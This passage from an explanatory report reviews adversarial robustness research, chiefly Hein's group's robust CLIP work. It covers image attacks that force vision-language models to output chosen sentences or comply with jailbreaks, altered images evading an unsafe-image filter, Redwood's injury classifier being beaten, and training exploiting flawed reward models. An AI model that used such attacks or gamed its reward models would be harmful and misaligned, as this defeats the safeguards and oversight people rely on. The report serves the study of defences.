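Croce and colleagues then trained their own model, starting from a robust ImageNet classifier. Their model kept 71.7% pixel accuracy under the 8/255 cap. On unaltered images it reached 92.7%, compared with 93.4% for the same type of model with ordinary training. Starting from a robust classifier cut the training time by a factor of up to six.

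Pixel accuracy overstates this result because large areas of background make up much of the score. A stricter measure divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by their combined area, then averages the results over all classes. On this measure, the model's score fell from 75.9% on unaltered images to 34.6% under attack. The model was far more robust than the earlier defence, but it still missed many objects.

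### Vision-language models

In 2023 the group moved from classifiers to models that write text. Schlarmann and Hein tested OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, and found that barely visible changes to a photograph could make it describe something completely different. An attacker could often make it produce a sentence of their choice. This danger differs from that of a mislabelled picture because the victim may be an honest user who uploads an image from the internet without knowing that someone has altered it.

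Schlarmann and colleagues looked for a defence that would work without retraining the whole model. Many vision-language models use CLIP, a component OpenAI released in 2021, to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A language model then takes the embedding as input. If an altered image produced nearly the same embedding as the original, the attack would barely affect the language model's output.

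Their method, FARE, trains a new version of CLIP to do this. Write φ₀(x) for the original CLIP's embedding of an image x, and φ(x + d) for the new version's embedding of the altered image. The aim is to

minimise over φ: Σᵢ max ‖φ(xᵢ + d) − φ₀(xᵢ)‖²,

where the maximum runs over all allowed changes d, and the double bars measure the distance between the two embeddings. This is adversarial training with a different loss. It needs no labels, and it keeps the new embeddings close to those the language model already knows, so developers can swap in the new component directly. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to label ImageNet pictures correctly under attack, which distorted its embeddings of other pictures.

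The training took about 0.2% of the computation used for the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then tested LLaVA, another open vision-language model, with each version of CLIP. The scores below are averages over two sets of image descriptions and two sets of questions about images. They combine different scales, so they are not percentages. The last column gives the share of attempts in which an attacker, under a 4/255 cap, forced LLaVA to produce a chosen sentence.

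| Version of CLIP | Unaltered images | Cap of 2/255 | Cap of 4/255 | Forced sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 100% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 0% |

FARE almost eliminated forced sentences and reduced ordinary performance much less than TeCoA did, but it did not make LLaVA reliable under attack. With the stronger version of FARE, LLaVA's score under attacks of size 4/255 was still only about a third of the original model's score on unaltered images, and its ordinary performance fell by about 15%. Some losses were much larger than the average. CLIP's accuracy on unaltered satellite photographs, which it had not been specifically trained to classify, fell from 62.6% to 18.3%.

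Schlarmann and colleagues also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests, an attack known as a jailbreak. With the original CLIP, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests without an attack and 24 under a moderate one. With FARE, it complied with 13 and 15. FARE prevented most of the increase caused by the attack, but it did not reduce compliance when there was no attack. It was also less effective against larger changes to the images, and the researchers warned that their test was preliminary and might overstate robustness.

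In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) questions FARE's central design choice. He argues that keeping a robust component close to the original CLIP limits how robust it can become. He found that large-scale adversarial training on images and text together was the critical factor for robust vision-language models. FARE takes much less compute, but it may not be able to reach the same robustness.

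### Research in 2025 and 2026

The group next applied its robust versions of CLIP to filters for unsafe images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a filter that the organisation LAION had used to remove sexual images from a public dataset of billions of pictures. The filter caught 99.6% of unsafe test images, but only 28.2% after an attacker with partial knowledge of the filter had altered them. Adding a detector built on FARE, and rejecting any image that either one flagged, raised the detection rate for altered images to at least 91.0%. However, the share of unaltered safe images that passed fell from 98.2% to 89.6%.

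Abad Rocamora and colleagues extended FARE to the part of CLIP that processes text. Instead of capping pixel changes, they capped the number of characters an attacker may insert, delete or replace. With one such change allowed, robust accuracy at sorting news articles by topic rose from 44.5% to 63.2%. Ordinary accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on the same task and from 74.7% to 72.6% on ImageNet. This threat model covers typing errors and similar tricks but excludes rewording, which is how many people try to get round a chatbot's rules. The researchers also did not test attacks that alter an image and its text together.

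Hein's newer work also covers longer interactions. In 2026 he and Schlarmann released a paper on image attacks against vision-language models in multi-turn conversations. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is funding Hein and Jonas Geiping, another machine learning researcher, to study how and why long periods of operation make AI systems less safe. Its project description does not mention adversarial examples or give the amount or date of the award.

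## Arguments and expert judgement: whether this research reduces risks from advanced AI

The case for research like Hein's is that AI systems' mistakes on altered images, though not expected to cause a catastrophe themselves, expose a weakness that could matter much more in powerful systems. Catherine Olsson, one of the grant's two investigators, made this case in a 2019 essay for a general audience.

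Olsson distinguished between unsolved research problems and real-world threat models, which describe what actual attackers want and can do. An unsolved research problem may match no real attack, but researchers study it because they can't yet solve it and expect to learn from trying. Olsson thought machine learning experts usually know the difference, while journalists and policymakers often miss it.

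Olsson sees adversarial examples with small changes as a proof of concept. They show that a classifier can make obvious mistakes, so a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making one. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, makes a similar point in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using a picture of a cat that a model labels as guacamole. The mistake itself doesn't matter, but Carlini thinks it reflects a fundamental problem, that it is easy to make any machine learning model behave arbitrarily badly in settings that do matter.

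### Average and worst-case performance

The argument depends on the difference between average and worst-case performance. A filter that misses one dangerous request in a million may be good enough in ordinary use. But someone who searches until they find a request the filter misses can then reuse that request as often as they like.

Olsson had already worked on this problem at Google Brain. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which Olsson co-wrote, argued that machine learning systems should never make confident mistakes, because avoiding them would protect against accidents as well as attacks. The paper proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. An attacker could submit any picture, as long as every human judge agreed on what it showed. A model could decline to answer when unsure, but a single confident mistake would defeat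 it. The first model to survive for 90 days would win the main prize.

The contest had no cap on pixel changes, so Olsson's own research was moving away from the threat models that Hein's group mostly uses. However, Brown and colleagues also planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, two of which changed pixels. They wanted to confirm that models could withstand these before opening the contest to every kind of attack. On this view, solving the narrow problem is a first step but would not be enough.

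### Whether the threat is realistic

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most papers on defences studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. Their example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the stream to work and don't mind obvious changes, so the attacker can crop the picture or film a television screen. A defence against invisible pixel changes would be little help. Someone trying to get an image past the unsafe-image filter that Hein's group studied in 2025 could make similarly obvious changes.

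Using evidence from industry, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and guesswork, and that companies treat adversarial examples as a low priority. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, asked why anyone should prioritise them when many attacks that are more common already get past detection. The paper also reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning or defences against them at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on standard benchmarks.

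Olsson's distinction answers part of this criticism. Gilmer and colleagues aimed their criticism at papers that claim to improve security, and they accepted that there are other reasons to study small changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that more powerful attackers could appear later. But supporters who treat small pixel changes as only a research problem must also accept that higher robust accuracy does not by itself make anyone safer, and that the benefit depends on whether the lessons carry over to other systems.

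### Classifiers and goal-directed systems

Another objection is that image classifiers have no goals. Many worries about advanced AI concern systems that competently pursue harmful aims, and making a classifier harder to fool would not change another system's aims.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, argues that adversarial vulnerability could undermine efforts to make advanced AI safe. Most plans for making an advanced system safe use other models to train or check it. For example, developers may train a reward model to score the main system's answers, then train the main system to get high scores. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training will push the main system towards them. These answers work like adversarial examples, with the training process acting as the attacker. The objection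 that real attackers don't compute gradients (the calculation of which small changes would help most) is much weaker here, because the training process does compute them.

FAR.AI rated the risk as high when developers train the main system directly on the helper's scores, and as low to medium when the main system only imitates examples or when developers use the helper only for checks. It was less worried about weaknesses in the main system itself, since a system with good aims could be exploitable without being dangerous.

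This reply makes robustness relevant to catastrophic risk, but FAR.AI did not conclude that funders should put more money into it. Machine learning researchers had already given the subject a lot of attention and made only modest progress. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about safety methods that would still work even if the models were vulnerable. It gave a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. By "solved", it meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These estimates are subjective, but they come from researchers who considered the problem important.

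### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested whether adversarial training could make a language system extremely reliable (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). In a simple task, one model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, blocked any sentence it judged to introduce an injury to a character. The researchers treated each injury it let through as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

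An attacker could change the text in any way, and no formula defined what counts as an injury, so the researchers could not rely on the automatic searches used for images. They paid contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. They then used GPT-3, a language model, to paraphrase these examples, and finally gave the contractors software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, they trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far.

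| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Attacks took about twice as long, but still less than an hour. The failure rate on ordinary stories was already so low that the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

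In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler gave a more negative assessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team had wanted a classifier that, as far as they could tell, never let a description of an injury through, and had fallen well short. After about 40 minutes with the software, a colleague wrote a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, too low to block the sentence. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. He also regretted that the team's first announcement had been too positive.

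Ziegler did not think the project showed that adversarial training can't work, because the classifier was small and the team had made avoidable mistakes. In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the injury in the exploding-eyes example when told to go through the text step by step. Redwood's Nate Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because the team had found the example by attacking a different model. A fair test would use the same software to attack GPT-3, just as AutoAttack searches for new adversarial examples for each model it tests.

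Redwood's classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without being any better aligned. Ziegler therefore wanted to study catastrophes that only a competent model could cause. A commenter called danieldewey, possibly the Daniel Dewey who investigated Hein's grant, found this direction "particularly interesting". Open Philanthropy adopted a similar restriction in its 2025 call for proposals.

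### Go-playing systems

If AI systems become robust as they become more capable, research on robustness is less urgent. The board game Go is a good test, because the best programs play far better than any human. In 2022, researchers including FAR.AI staff trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, even though the attacker lost to human amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group, a threat that KataGo failed to detect.

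Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They also built a new program on a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table shows how often an attacker won when the defended program searched very deeply, using 65,536 steps per move.

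| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 78% |

All three of these attackers used versions of the same ring-shaped trap, which humans can easily learn to avoid. The programs learned to defend against the versions they had seen but not against new ones. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defender, then beat it in 81% of games at 512 search steps per move.

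The defences did make attacks harder. The same new attacker won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. Even so, the results are strong evidence that greater capability can't be relied on to bring robustness. Go is a more favourable setting than most real-world tasks because it has clear rules, a limited set of moves and, in the researchers' view, no basic conflict between playing well and being robust.

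The study supports robustness research in general more than it supports work on images. Tseng and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was that Go programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which image classifiers do not do.

### Images, language models and recent evidence

Rando, Zhang and colleagues take a discouraging view of the field's first decade in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a position paper for a 2025 workshop. Even robustness to small pixel changes, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved. Their co-authors include Carlini and Florian Tramèr, whose doctoral research Open Philanthropy had supported at Stanford.

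They argue that language models make the situation worse because there is no limit on what an attacker can write, and people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. In 2025, human attackers still found worse failures than automated searches did, so developers could not simply automate the search and train against its results.

Testing is also harder, because researchers often use one language model to judge whether another's answer is harmful, and an attack may make the judge err as well. A developer could also build the same judge into the defence and block every answer it flags as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score while letting through every harmful answer that the judge fails to flag. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes tests hard to repeat.

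Rando and colleagues still recommend simple, well-defined problems for scientific work, because researchers can measure progress on them. They also see little hope for the broader problems if the field cannot solve the narrow ones. This is the best current argument for work like Hein's, but it justifies the research as science and doesn't show that progress on images will lead to progress on language models.

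*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported that language models were still vulnerable to jailbreaks and that developers' own attempts to break their models regularly missed failures before release. Companies therefore have incomplete evidence about a model's robustness when they decide whether to release it.

New evidence weakens the argument that resistance to small pixel changes will also make models reliable in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested several versions of CLIP, whose image component Hein's group has worked to make robust. A robust version got 34.2% of images right on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard, and 31.6% on a set of photographs containing misleading written words. Ordinary CLIP did better on both. SigLIP2, a newer model, was the most robust in nearly every test, possibly because its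 training data was more varied.

### A survey of experts

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. Respondents rated importance and tractability from 1 to 5, only for areas they knew. Importance meant whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score out of 25 and ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each question.

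| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to underspecification | 4.17 | 3.67 | 15.28 | 26 | 6 |
| Adversarial training on model outputs | 3.80 | 3.60 | 13.68 | 42 | 5 |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 | 4 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 | 4 |

Among the ranked areas, the closest match to Hein's research is robustness to perturbations (changes to an input). It came 65th, with both averages near the neutral score of 3. The survey also included a closer match, adversarial robustness in vision and perception systems, but too few people rated it for O'Brien and colleagues to rank it. The highest-ranked areas were mostly about forecasting, testing and monitoring dangerous capabilities.

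The exact rank is unreliable because only four people rated the area. If one of them had given one more point on each question, the area would have ranked 56th. The problem affects the whole list, since even the top area had only three ratings for importance. The survey also focused on language models and took place almost four years after Open Philanthropy recommended Hein's grant. The low score is weak evidence that robustness to small changes was a poor choice for new money in 2025, and even weaker evidence that it was one in 2021.
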